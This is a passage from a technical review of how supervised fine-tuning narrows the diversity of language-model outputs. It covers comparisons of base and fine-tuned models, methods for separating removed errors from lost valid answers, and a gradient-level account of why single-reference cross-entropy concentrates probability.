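Olmo 3 is a single model family with very large SFT datasets, so its results don't show whether a small, ordinary fine-tuning run has the same effect. Klypa and Cherednichenko tested this with Alpaca, a dataset of about 52,000 instructions, each with one machine-written answer. They trained for one pass through the data using QLoRA, which saves memory by storing the models' weights at reduced precision and training only small added matrices. They then sampled ten answers per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, cutting each off at 64 tokens.

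In one test, the models wrote endings to 100 stories, given the first four sentences of each. In the other, they answered 129 short, general questions. The scores below are Self-BLEU, so higher numbers mean less diversity.

| Model | Stories, before SFT | Stories, after | Short prompts, before SFT | Short prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 45.0 |
| Mistral-12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 44.5 |
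| Pythia-12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 44.5 |
| Phi-4-14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 17.6 | 46.6 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 31.5 | 44.9 |

OLMo-2, Mistral and Pythia are the clearest cases because they had only been pretrained before SFT and had no preference or reward training afterward. After SFT, their overlap at least roughly doubled on stories and more than tripled on short prompts, so SFT was enough to reduce variety in wording.

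Qwen-3, which had already been through post-training, is an exception only on stories. On short prompts, its overlap rose from 31.5 to 44.9. When Klypa and Cherednichenko repeated the experiment with UltraFeedback, another instruction dataset, Qwen-3's overlap on stories also rose slightly, to 25.6. The other five models' outputs narrowed on both tests with this dataset too.

The six models' story scores ranged from 9.3 to 24.9 before SFT, but only from 22.3 to 24.8 afterward. On short prompts, every model except Pythia ended between 44.5 and 46.6. This suggests that the data and training method largely set the level of variety after SFT, whatever the model's starting level. A varied base model then loses variety, while a model that is already narrower may gain some. This would also explain why Qwen-3's stories became slightly more varied and why Olmo 3 Instruct recovered part of what Think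 had lost.

If this is right, it qualifies Klypa and Cherednichenko's claim that diversity loss is inherent to the standard SFT pipeline. Their results support the claim for base models fine-tuned on datasets like these two, but do not show that every SFT dataset would reduce a model's diversity to a similar level. Nor do they identify the cause, because Alpaca's machine-written answers may themselves be uniform and each instruction has only one answer.

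Some of the variety lost in SFT was bad writing. An AI judge scored OLMo-2's story endings at 3.7 out of 5 before SFT and 4.8 after, and quality rose for all six models on both tests.

The low-precision training probably did not create the effect. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B without it, overlap on short prompts was higher, at 52.7 instead of 44.5. The 64-token limit matters more for interpretation, because two stories can begin alike and diverge later. After SFT, outputs of 256 and 512 tokens had similar overlap on stories and slightly higher overlap on short prompts, but the published comparison at those lengths leaves out the base models.

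### Why the studies disagree

Other studies have reached different conclusions about which stage matters most. Karouzos and colleagues contrast their results with *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2025), by Guo and colleagues, which reports that SFT has little effect on diversity. They also cite *Mind the Gap* (2025), by Peeperkorn and colleagues, where diversity in narrative writing dropped most steeply at DPO, and *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025), by Dang and colleagues, where SFT raised first-attempt accuracy but lowered pass@k. Differences in data, measures and comparison points could explain much of the disagreement.

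Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the breadth of the SFT data explains the conflict with Guo's team, and that Think might have narrowed less with answers from more than two teachers. The summaries that Kirk's team used for SFT fit this idea because many Reddit users wrote them. Part of Instruct's recovery fits it too. But no study here varied only the number of sources.

The choice of measure may matter just as much. In the Olmo 3 data, the distinct n-gram score rose between the base model and the Think SFT checkpoint on ten of the 15 tasks, while embedding distance fell on all of them. A researcher who measured only wording could have concluded that SFT had little effect on the model, or even made its outputs more varied. Guo's team studied linguistic diversity along several dimensions, so different measures could explain some of the disagreement.

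The two current studies also disagree about wording. Klypa and Cherednichenko found much more overlap after SFT, whereas distinct n-grams mostly increased in Olmo 3. Klypa and Cherednichenko sampled short texts at temperature 1, while the Olmo 3 team allowed very long ones at 0.6, where a base model is more likely to get stuck repeating itself. Consistent with this, distinct n-grams rose most on stories, contested questions and real user requests, which also had the longest answers on average. The wording results from the short samples are therefore easier to interpret, though they don't show whether the stories differed in meaning.

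The order of training may explain the conflict with *Mind the Gap*. On stories, DPO lowered diversity by only 6 points for Think and 9 for Instruct, but SFT had already removed about half of the base model's diversity in both lines. If SFT had left more diversity, DPO might have caused the largest drop, as it did for Instruct on several other tasks. Testing this would require running the same DPO stage on SFT checkpoints that differ in diversity but are otherwise alike.

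Conclusions about the effect of SFT also depend on what it is compared with. Kirk's finding that RLHF narrows a model more than SFT alone is consistent with the finding that SFT narrows a base model, because both can happen in the same training sequence. The two current studies that include a base model measured only per-prompt diversity, so they do not show whether SFT makes a model's answers to different prompts more alike.

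### The base model is already narrower than its data

All of these losses are relative to base models, which are already less diverse than human text. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, compared three families of open models, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, with the public text they were trained on. They gave each model three to five tokens from a training document, had it write the next two to four, and compared its continuations with those in the documents.

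Each prefix had only one real continuation, so the study could not measure human variety prompt by prompt. It instead used a conditional version of the Vendi score, which divides the effective number of different prefix-and-continuation pairs by the effective number of different prefixes. This ratio measures the variety that the prefixes do not explain. The table shows the results for 20,000 samples.

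| Source of the continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 338.6 | 262.6 | 260.0 |
| Model, sampling from its full distribution | 297.3 | 241.8 | 238.5 |
| Model, sampling with a top-p cut-off | 287.3 | 232.2 | 229.6 |
| Model, always taking the likeliest token | 218.9 | 176.4 | 179.4 |

Even when they sampled from the full distribution, the models produced less varied text than they were trained on, by 12% for OLMo and about 8% for the other two. These gaps were much larger than the variation between five repeated evaluations. Always choosing the most likely token widened them to between 31% and 35%, so the sampling method accounted for most, but not all, of the larger gaps.

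RL-Zero kept 93% of its base model's diversity, but even a model that kept all of it could still be less varied than the people who wrote the training text. The 8% to 12% gap cannot simply be added to the 62% loss at SFT, because Wu and Farnia measured the next two to four tokens across thousands of different prefixes, while the Olmo 3 figure comes from whole answers to the same prompt. A gap over a few tokens might grow or shrink over a full story.

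## How to tell removed errors from lost valid answers

Fine-tuning is supposed to remove a base model's wrong and off-topic answers, so a measured drop in diversity reflects this intended effect and possibly a loss of valid answers too.

### The quality-control objection

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that the apparent loss is mostly harmless. They compared Llama 2 7B, a base model, with Llama 2 Chat, the assistant Meta built from it, on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers shared about twice as much vocabulary with one another as the base model's did (0.36 against 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1). They were also about eleven times as long, and GPT-4 rated their helpfulness at 4.8 out of 5, against 2.2 for the base model's.

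To find out what had disappeared, the researchers had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base-model answer was and how fully the chat model's answer covered its content. On the open-ended requests, the base-model answers whose content the chat model left out tended to be unhelpful, and the chat model usually covered the content of the helpful ones.

Lake and colleagues also sorted the answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model mostly presented both sides and did so consistently. Five sampled answers from the chat model would therefore vary less, but each would usually include more points of view. They describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, in which views vary across samples, to Overton pluralism, in which a single answer covers the range of reasonable views. Per-prompt diversity measures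 can miss Overton pluralism entirely.

This is a strong case for questions that ask for information, but Llama 2 Chat had been through both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison does not isolate SFT. The helpfulness ratings may also hide some losses. If GPT-4 rates long, balanced answers higher, it will mark down a short answer that defends one legitimate view, and the loss of that view will look like the removal of an error. Lake and colleagues also caution that they tested only two sets of English questions and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

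Long answers can also omit views. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,208 people in the United States and measured how well eight models' answers to 60 questions covered their viewpoints. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1. The study had no base models for comparison, so we can't tell from these scores whether fine-tuning removed the missing views. Combining several answers into one also works only for some tasks, such as listing arguments, and not for others, such as writing a single story.

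### Measuring only the correct answers

When a program can check the answers, an evaluator can test the objection directly by measuring diversity over all samples and again over the correct ones. If fine-tuning had removed only errors, the second figure would not fall. The share of the drop that remains among correct answers is

(C_base − C_tuned) / (A_base − A_tuned),

where A is the diversity of all answers and C the diversity of the correct ones.

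Karouzos and colleagues ran this test on six tasks in their Olmo 3 study. They measured mean embedding distance and counted only prompts with at least two correct answers. They report that about 83% of the drop remained on IFEval, a set of instructions with checkable format rules. The share was 57% to 64% on mathematics and 38% on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, but less than 10% on HumanEval. They conclude that how far the objection holds depends on the task.

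Those shares describe post-training as a whole. They can also be calculated for SFT alone from the paper's per-task averages, using the Think checkpoint saved right after SFT.

| Task | All answers, base | All answers, after SFT | Correct only, base | Correct only, after SFT | Share of drop remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.180 | 97% |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.054 | 0.119 | 0.051 | 74% |
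| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.107 | 0.145 | 0.080 | 71% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.061 | 0.135 | 0.060 | 68% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.081 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 66% |

These shares are higher than those in the paper's text, most of all on MBPP. The same subtraction for the finished models also gives higher shares (62% to 65% on MBPP), so the difference does not come from looking at SFT alone. The exact percentages are uncertain, but both calculations rank IFEval first, then mathematics, then MBPP. In both, removing errors does not explain most of the narrowing on mathematics.

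The results at the two extremes need the most caution. On IFEval, "correct" means only that an answer obeyed the format rules. A rambling answer with the required number of paragraphs passes, so some of the variety that disappeared may have been poor content. On HumanEval, the base model solved only 14% of problems within sixteen attempts, so it could have produced two correct programs for only a few problems, probably easy ones with an obvious solution. The share on HumanEval is low mostly because the base model had little valid variety to lose.

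The choice of measure matters for code too. Correct MBPP programs became much more alike in structure after SFT, with the average distance between their syntax trees falling from 0.93 in the base model to 0.53.

The two models' correct answers are also hard to compare because the tuned model solves more problems, so its correct answers come from a different set. Althoubi (2026) faced the same difficulty when comparing wrong answers in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, and repeated the analysis using only problems on which both versions made at least two errors. An evaluator can likewise compare correct answers using only problems on which both models gave at least two correct answers.

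Comparisons also need to control for answer length. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained copies of a small Qwen assistant on GSM8K, some with reinforcement learning and some by fine-tuning on their own correct solutions. Among correct solutions, the share of distinct three-word sequences was 15% lower after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, and still 14% lower when all solutions were cut to the same length. The reinforcement-learning model also gave fewer different final answers, but mostly because it made fewer mistakes. The experiment compares two kinds of further training, so it does not measure what SFT does to a base model, but it shows that the same models can have a real gap in variety on one measure and a misleading raw gap on another.

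Pass@k did not reliably distinguish these models at 8 or 32 attempts. It depends only on how often a model is right, so ten correct solutions by ten methods count the same as one correct solution repeated ten times.

### More valid answers that are more alike

Suppose a base model produces 4 correct solutions in 16 attempts, each by a different method. After fine-tuning, all 16 are correct, but 12 use one method and the other 4 each use a different new method. The tuned model produces five methods instead of four, but two randomly chosen correct solutions are much more likely to use the same method. Whether the model has narrowed depends on whether the evaluator counts distinct valid answers or measures how much valid answers differ from each other.

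This distinction explains some results that seem to contradict the losses in Olmo 3. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) sampled 256 solutions per competition mathematics problem and grouped those with similar wording. SFT on a stronger model's reasoning produced more groups of correct solutions, whereas reinforcement learning produced fewer groups of both correct and incorrect solutions. But a model that is right more often has more correct solutions to sort into groups, so the count can rise even if the solutions become more alike. Matsutani and colleagues also compared whole solutions, including the reasoning, whereas Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning.

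*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best support for the quality-control objection. The researchers asked Llama models for programs that took a specified kind of input but could do anything with it. A program was valid if it ran without errors, and two programs were different if they gave different outputs on the same inputs. When invalid programs earned no credit, SFT and all the later training methods scored higher than the base models. Among valid programs alone, however, models with preference or reward training repeated themselves more than SFT models. The researchers did not report how SFT models compared with base models on valid programs alone, so the study does not show whether SFT narrowed them.

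The number of distinct valid answers may be what matters to someone generating a large dataset, but how much the valid answers differ matters more to someone who will look at only three.

### The gain from voting

A practical sign of narrowing is that extra samples stop improving accuracy. On GSM8K, taking the most common answer from 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised the finished Think model's by only 0.4 points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to Think's near-identical correct answers.

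The raw gains exaggerate the contrast, because Think was already right 93% of the time and could gain at most 7 points. Althoubi proposes dividing the gain by the largest gain possible. By that measure, voting achieved about 55% of the possible gain for the base model and about 6% for Think, which is still a large difference. In one of Althoubi's other comparisons, the correction removes the difference altogether. Voting over eight answers added 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 for others, but both groups achieved a quarter of their possible gain.

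Comparing models with similar accuracy is fairer still. On algebra, Think with its reasoning turned off and one of the RL-Zero models both scored about 49% on the first attempt. Voting added 7 points for Think and 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were about twice as varied as Think's.

A small gain from voting does not prove that valid answers have disappeared. Voting on a mathematics problem counts only final answers, so ten correct methods help no more than one method repeated ten times. The result also depends on how the wrong answers are spread, because a correct answer that appears in a minority of samples loses if the wrong answers agree. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a correct answer that appears in only 20% of samples and still wins because all the wrong answers differ.

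Althoubi found that wrong answers can become more alike. The study compared two Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, the model repeated the same wrong answer more often with reasoning. A poor voting gain is therefore a reason to run the correct-only test, but it can't replace that test.

### Stories and contested questions

Stories have no answer key, but people and AI judges can still rate them. An AI judge preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the finished models' stories were 63% less diverse in meaning. By the Vendi score, the base model's 16 stories per prompt amounted to about 6.9 different ones, compared with 2.9 after SFT in Think and 2.6 at the end of both lines. The judge compared individual stories, so its preferences didn't reflect how varied each set of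 16 was.

Shypula and colleagues score a pair of stories by multiplying the quality scores of both stories by how different they are. Suppose two stories from a base model each score 0.4 for quality and their difference is 0.8, while two from a tuned model each score 0.9 and their difference is 0.3. The tuned model gets the higher combined score, 0.24 against 0.13, although its stories are far more alike. In their tests, SFT models also beat base models on the combined score while scoring lower on difference alone. The combined score is useful for choosing a model, but it does not show whether tuning has removed good stories.

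To tell removed errors from lost valid answers, an evaluator can set a minimum quality, discard the stories below it from both models, and measure the variety of the rest. The result depends on the judge, which may reject unusual stories simply because they are unusual.

Contested questions are harder still, because no one can mark one political or moral position as correct. On such questions in the Olmo 3 study, the embedding distance between answers fell by 78% from the base model to the final Think model, with most of the drop at SFT. Some of that drop may reflect the shift Lake and colleagues describe, from one-sided answers to answers that each present several views. Karouzos and colleagues found slightly more contradiction than agreement among Think's answers (an NLI diversity just above 1), but incoherence could also explain that.

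An evaluator can instead list the distinct views in each model's answers and check which ones disappear after fine-tuning. *DIVERGE* (2026) proposes a similar measure that splits long answers into viewpoints and counts how many do not overlap. People still have to decide which of the missing views were reasonable. For some uses, how often each view appears also matters. A researcher simulating a survey needs answers that vary as the population's do, and a model that always presents both sides cannot provide them.

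### Deciding whether a drop is a defect

Telling removed errors from lost valid answers starts with deciding which differences between answers a user would want for the task. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) define eight types of task, each with its own kind of meaningful variety. In a small study, AI judges that used these definitions matched people's judgements of whether two answers really differed (correlations of 0.90 to 0.94) better than embedding distance did (0.78).

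After excluding invalid answers from both models, evaluators should treat a drop in diversity as a defect only if the differences that users want have shrunk among the remaining answers.

| Task | Differences that matter | When a drop is a defect |
|---|---|---|
| A question with one right answer | None | Never by itself; check accuracy instead |
| Mathematics and code | Method of solution | Correct solutions are more alike, and the user or later training needs alternatives |
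| A choice among many right answers | Which answer the model gives | Valid options have become rare or disappeared |
| Stories | Plot, setting, characters and style | Stories above the minimum quality are more alike |
| Advice and contested questions | Views and recommendations | Reasonable views are missing even when all the answers are read together |

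## Why cross-entropy on one reference response concentrates probability

The training objective is a common explanation for narrowing. *SED-SFT* (2026), which proposes a more selective objective, states that cross-entropy reduces diversity by driving the model onto the single path in the reference response. The arithmetic of a training step supports part of this. But cross-entropy does not favour certainty in general, so a complete explanation must also cover the data, the length of training and what the base model had already learned.

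### The gradient for one token

A model first computes a raw score, or logit, z for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zₖ). If token i is the reference, the loss (with natural logarithms) is

L = −ln pᵢ = −zᵢ + ln Σ exp(zₖ).

The derivative of L is pᵢ − 1 with respect to the reference token's logit, and pⱼ with respect to any other token's logit. A training step of size η moves the logits in the opposite direction, raising the reference token's logit by η(1 − pᵢ) and lowering every other token's logit by η times its own probability.

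*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four tokens whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The third token is the reference, so a step of size 1 changes the logits by −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. The reference token's unnormalised probability becomes 0.2 × e^0.8, or 0.445. The four new values add up to 1.026, so its probability after the step is 0.43. The table continues the example by applying the same rule repeatedly.

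| Steps | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (reference) | Token 4 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

The first step more than doubles the reference's probability, but entropy barely falls because the reference has replaced another token as the most likely one. A step half as large would have raised the entropy to 1.88 bits. If the reference had been token 1, which was already the most likely, a full step would have cut the entropy to 1.56 bits. Training on answers to which the base model assigns low probability can therefore broaden its distribution for a while, but the distribution narrows once the reference is clearly more likely than the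 alternatives.

The alternatives also become closer in probability. Token 1 starts out four times as likely as token 4 but is only 1.8 times as likely after ten steps, because the most likely alternatives lose the most at each step. As with the fruits, a higher temperature would not restore the difference. A temperature of about 4.3 would bring the reference token back from 92% to 43%, its level after one step. The other tokens would then have 20%, 19% and 17%, instead of the 26%, 22% and 9% they had after that step.

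Li and colleagues make two criticisms of cross-entropy training. First, each update lowers the logit of every token other than the reference, even suitable alternatives. When the reference is "I like coffee", for example, the update also lowers the logit of "tea". Second, training keeps raising the reference token's logit until its probability reaches 1. Their objective, GEM, changes both features of the gradient. The first criticism holds for any single update, but the second holds only if the data never show a different answer in the same context.

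### From one token to a whole answer

In a real model, all tokens and prompts share the weights that training changes, so the logits cannot move independently as they do in the table. The gradient for an answer sums the contributions from every position, each calculated with the reference's earlier tokens as context. Training therefore directly adjusts the probabilities of later tokens only in those contexts. If a sampled answer departs from the reference early, the effect of training on the rest of the answer depends on how far the updates carry over to contexts that the model did not train on.

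Small changes in token probabilities also compound over a long answer. Suppose an answer has 20 points at which the wording or content could differ. If the model gives the reference token a probability of 0.5 at each point, it reproduces the whole reference about once in a million samples. At 0.9 it does so in 12% of samples, and at 0.99 in 82%. A model can give each reference token a high probability and still produce varied answers, then lose most of that variety as those probabilities rise from 0.9 to 0.99.

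### What happens with two references

Suppose the training data contain the same prompt twice, once with "apple" as the reference and once with "banana". If the model gives each answer a probability of one half, the "apple" example raises the logit of "apple" by 0.5η, where η is the learning rate, and the "banana" example lowers it by the same amount. The two updates cancel, and the average loss is 1 bit, the lowest possible for these two examples. A model that gave "apple" 90% and "banana" 10% would have an average loss of about 1.74 bits, and one that was certain of "apple" would have an infinite loss on the "banana" example.

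Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, studies a simplified model in which only the last layer of weights is trained and that layer is large enough to fit the data. The paper proves that gradient descent makes the probabilities of the tokens that follow a context in the training set proportional to their frequencies, and drives the probabilities of all other tokens towards zero. When a context has only one reference, the probability of its next token therefore approaches one.

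By the same proof, adding a second reference would preserve only some of the entropy. If tokens 2 and 3 in the example above appeared equally often as references, the model would end up giving each a probability of one half, and the probabilities of tokens 1 and 4 would still fall to zero. The entropy would be 1 bit, compared with zero for a single reference and 1.85 bits before training.

There is also evidence that fine-tuned models can stay calibrated in practice, meaning that answers they give with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. To measure this, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They argue that cross-entropy should produce calibration because a model that was right only 60% of the time when it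 was 70% confident could reduce its loss on new data by lowering its confidence, and training should make such an easy improvement. The argument covers pretraining and SFT, but not preference or reward training.

One study compared three models from the same lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was badly calibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better. This is the strongest evidence here against blaming the cross-entropy loss itself, though it comes from questions with one right answer. Calibration also does not guarantee variety. A model that always gives the same correct answer is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that accurately reproduces a monotonous dataset.

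Pretraining uses the same objective as SFT, and most contexts in the pretraining text also have a single continuation, because long passages rarely repeat exactly. Yet the base models that Wu and Farnia tested stayed nearly as varied as their training text. Li and colleagues accept that the problem is milder in pretraining, which they attribute to the size of the dataset.

### Certainty on the training references

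When every training prompt has one reference response, a model can lower its training loss towards zero by assigning each reference a probability close to one. This is true even if people would give many different answers to the same prompt, because the training data don't include those other answers.

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied linear classifiers trained on separable data, meaning that some setting of the weights gives every training example its correct label. Scaling up these weights changes no label but makes every prediction more confident, as lowering the temperature does. No finite setting of the weights minimises the loss, so gradient descent keeps enlarging them. Their size grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, while the training loss falls roughly as one over that number. Similarly, the alternatives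 in the four-token example together hold 8% of the probability after ten steps and would hold less than 1% after a hundred.

The same paper reports on an image classifier trained for thousands of epochs, or passes over its data. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its error on validation images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The model chose the right label more often, but it became far too confident when it was wrong. Soudry and colleagues recommend using the error rate rather than the loss to decide when to stop training. That advice suits a classifier but may not suit someone who wants varied answers, because the rising loss is a sign that the model's probabilities are getting worse.

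Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in larger networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Once a large network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one 110-layer network, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test loss rose. Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, while those trained with stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, tended to be better calibrated. Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim that these factors cause miscalibration.

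An image usually has one correct label, so a classifier's certainty does little harm except when the classifier is mistaken. A prompt that asks for a story has many good answers, so a language model is wrong to be certain of any one of them. If fine-tuning goes on long enough to produce overconfidence, it should therefore reduce a language model's variety more than it reduces a classifier's accuracy.

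Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, argue that something similar probably happens in reasoning models. They illustrate it with a linear classifier that samples answers according to its probabilities. As training enlarged the weights, the classifier's chance of being right on each test example moved towards 0 or 1, so average accuracy rose while pass@k fell. For example, a model with a 60% chance of solving each of two problems has a pass@2 of 84%. If its chances become 99% and 31%, its average accuracy rises to 65% but its pass@2 falls to 76%, because a second attempt at the harder problem often fails too. Since the classifier has only one right and one wrong answer to choose from, this example shows that extra attempts can become less useful, but not that a model loses good alternative answers.

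### When similar prompts can stand in for several answers

A dataset with one reference per prompt may still contain thousands of ways to ask for a fruit, with different fruits as the references. Whether these prompts act like one prompt with many references depends on how far training on one affects the others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out a formula from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland. After a small training step on prompt x, the change in the log-probabilities of answers to another prompt x′ is approximately

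Δ log p(y | x′) ≈ −η A K G.

G is the gradient from the first section, which is each token's probability, with 1 subtracted for the reference token. K measures how similarly the model's logits on the two prompts respond to changes in its weights, and A accounts for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. If K is near zero, the step on x barely changes the model's predictions on x′.

Suppose one prompt has "apple" as its reference, another has "banana", and a step on either prompt moves the other's logits by a share s of the amount it moves its own. If the model starts at one half for each fruit, each prompt's own reference pushes it towards certainty, while the other's reference pulls it back s times as hard. The net push is 1 − s of what it would be without the other prompt. If s is 1, the updates cancel and both prompts stay at one half. If s is 0.9, the model still becomes certain,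 but takes about ten times as many steps. In real models s changes during training, so this is only a sketch. It suggests that similar prompts can preserve variety in a short run and stop doing so in a long one, because a large model can eventually distinguish them.

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) deliberately labelled 30% of the cats in a set of pictures as objects, then trained a classifier to distinguish animals from objects until it reproduced every training label. On new pictures, it labelled roughly 30% of cats as objects, while other animals were largely unaffected. The classifier therefore preserved the proportion across cats as a group, even though it predicted only one label for each picture. The proportions no longer matched when training stopped early or the network was too weak to distinguish cats from dogs. Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that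 classifiers of this kind reproduce the training proportions within any group they could learn to recognise.

Nakkiran and Bansal prove this, under mild assumptions, for a method that gives each new input the label of its nearest training example. A language model that behaved like this would, for example, always answer "apple" to "Name a fruit" and always answer "banana" to "Tell me a fruit". It would have no per-prompt diversity even though its answers varied across prompts. The paper studied classifiers' single most likely labels, so applying its result to sampled text is an inference.

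Prompts are interchangeable only if they call for answers from the same pool and their wording does not predict which of those answers the reference gives. "Name a fruit" and "Tell me a fruit" meet this condition, but "Name a yellow fruit" and "Name a fruit for a pie" do not, since the model should learn a different answer for each. Most open-ended prompts are partly interchangeable. Stories about a lighthouse and a dragon need different plots, but they could share a narrator's tone, an opening or names. If the references vary in these respects for no reason visible in the prompt, the model has to spread its probability across the variations until it has memorized the individual examples.

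This may be why Kirk and colleagues' summarisation model kept so much variety in wording, because a Reddit post would contain few clues to the habits of the person who summarised it. But the specific facts in each summary depended on the post, so summaries of other posts could not supply alternatives.

Other training examples show the model alternative continuations more often at the start of an answer than later on. Thousands of answers may face the same choice of first sentence. Two hundred tokens later, the earlier text often identifies one training example, so the model can put nearly all its probability on that example's next token without fitting any other example worse.

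### Uniform references

Outputs can also narrow without the model being overconfident. If "apple" is the reference in 97% of the fruit prompts, a model that outputs "apple" 97% of the time has fitted the data correctly. A model that fits the references perfectly has the same entropy as they do, even if that entropy is low.

Reference responses can discuss thousands of subjects and still share habits, such as restating the question at the start, avoiding taking a side and closing with the same kind of advice. Training on similar prompts reinforces each habit, because all of their references push the model toward it. The evasive replies of text-davinci-002 fit this pattern.

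A single epoch is a useful test case because the model sees each reference only once, so memorising one cannot lower the loss on a later repetition. The model can lower its loss on new references only by learning things that carry over to them, which are mostly features that the references share. Most of the models that Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned on Alpaca narrowed within one epoch and finished at similar levels. This suggests that they were learning Alpaca's common style, although forgetting could also have contributed.

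Restoring variety requires varied reference responses. Adding examples from the same uniform source should not help, since they strengthen the same habits, and in some experiments larger datasets narrowed models' outputs further.

### Forgetting alternatives that the data never show

Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute narrowing partly to forgetting and partly to what they call ignorance, in which the model overfits the dominant patterns in the fine-tuning data and neglects the rare ones. Through forgetting, the model loses variety that the fine-tuning data doesn't contain.

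Suppose a base model gives a fifth of its stories unhappy endings, and the fine-tuning data consist of recipes, business emails and cheerful travel advice. The data contain no evidence about how stories should end. But the updates that make the emails cheerful change weights that the stories also use, so when K is above zero, the stories become more cheerful too, and no training example counteracts this. The same happens on a smaller scale within a single prompt when "tea" loses probability because the reference response used "coffee".

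Li and colleagues consider the loss of diversity and the loss of knowledge closely connected, since a model must retain knowledge about several plausible answers to keep producing them. But a model can lose diversity without losing knowledge. For example, it might write an unhappy ending to a story on request but never produce one unprompted. A simple test is to ask for the missing kind of answer. If the fine-tuned model produces it as well as the base model did, the knowledge remains and only the default has changed.

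*SRFT* (2025) infers from indirect evidence that SFT can move a model too far from its base model. The researchers represented each model by its token probabilities across a set of prompts, then compared the distances between models. When reinforcement learning followed SFT, the model improved while moving back towards the base model. The distances do not show which answers SFT had removed, or whether those answers came back.

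### Telling the causes apart

All three causes raise the probability of the answers in the training data, so a fall in entropy alone cannot distinguish them. The most informative extra measurement is the loss on held-out references, which are answers from the same source as the training data to prompts the model did not train on. If the model's probabilities are accurate, this loss should roughly equal the model's average entropy at the same positions, and a much higher loss means the model is overconfident.

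After ten steps in the four-token example, the model's entropy was 0.52 bits. If held-out references contained the four tokens in the original proportions, the average loss would be about 4.13 bits, a clear sign of overconfidence. If 92% of the references contained token 3 and the rest contained the other tokens in the proportions the model predicted, the loss would also be 0.52 bits. The model would be equally narrow in both cases, but in the second its probabilities would match the data.

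| What to check | Certainty on the training references | Uniform references | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| When narrowing appears | Grows over repeated epochs | Mostly during the first epoch | Grows as the weights move away from the base model |
| Variety on prompts like the training data | Per-prompt diversity falls; across-prompt diversity can hold up | Both fall to about the level of the references | Answers that the data never show become rare |
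| Loss on held-out references | Rises while training loss keeps falling | Falls along with training loss | May fall, while loss on other text rises |
| Prompts unlike the training data | Less affected | Affected where the shared style carries over | Base model's answers and unrelated skills decline |
| What should help | Fewer epochs or several references per prompt | More varied references | Mixing in pretraining text or limiting changes to the weights |

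These predictions follow from the mechanisms, but observing just one of them is weak evidence. For instance, forgetting can begin in the first epoch, and a model may become certain sooner if the dataset is small or contains near-duplicates. The causes also interact, because uniform references leave little difference between the responses to similar prompts, and that difference is the main check on the model's certainty.

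A small experiment can separate the effects of the references, certainty and forgetting better than measurements on one finished model. A developer trains two copies of the base model on the same prompts, one with references from a single source and the other with references from many writers, and saves checkpoints after one epoch and after several. A gap between the two models after one epoch points to the references. If both models narrow on the training prompts, and narrow further with more epochs, that points to certainty. To check for forgetting, the developer also tests both models on kinds of prompt that neither dataset contains, and looks for answers that the base model gave but both fine-tuned models have lost.

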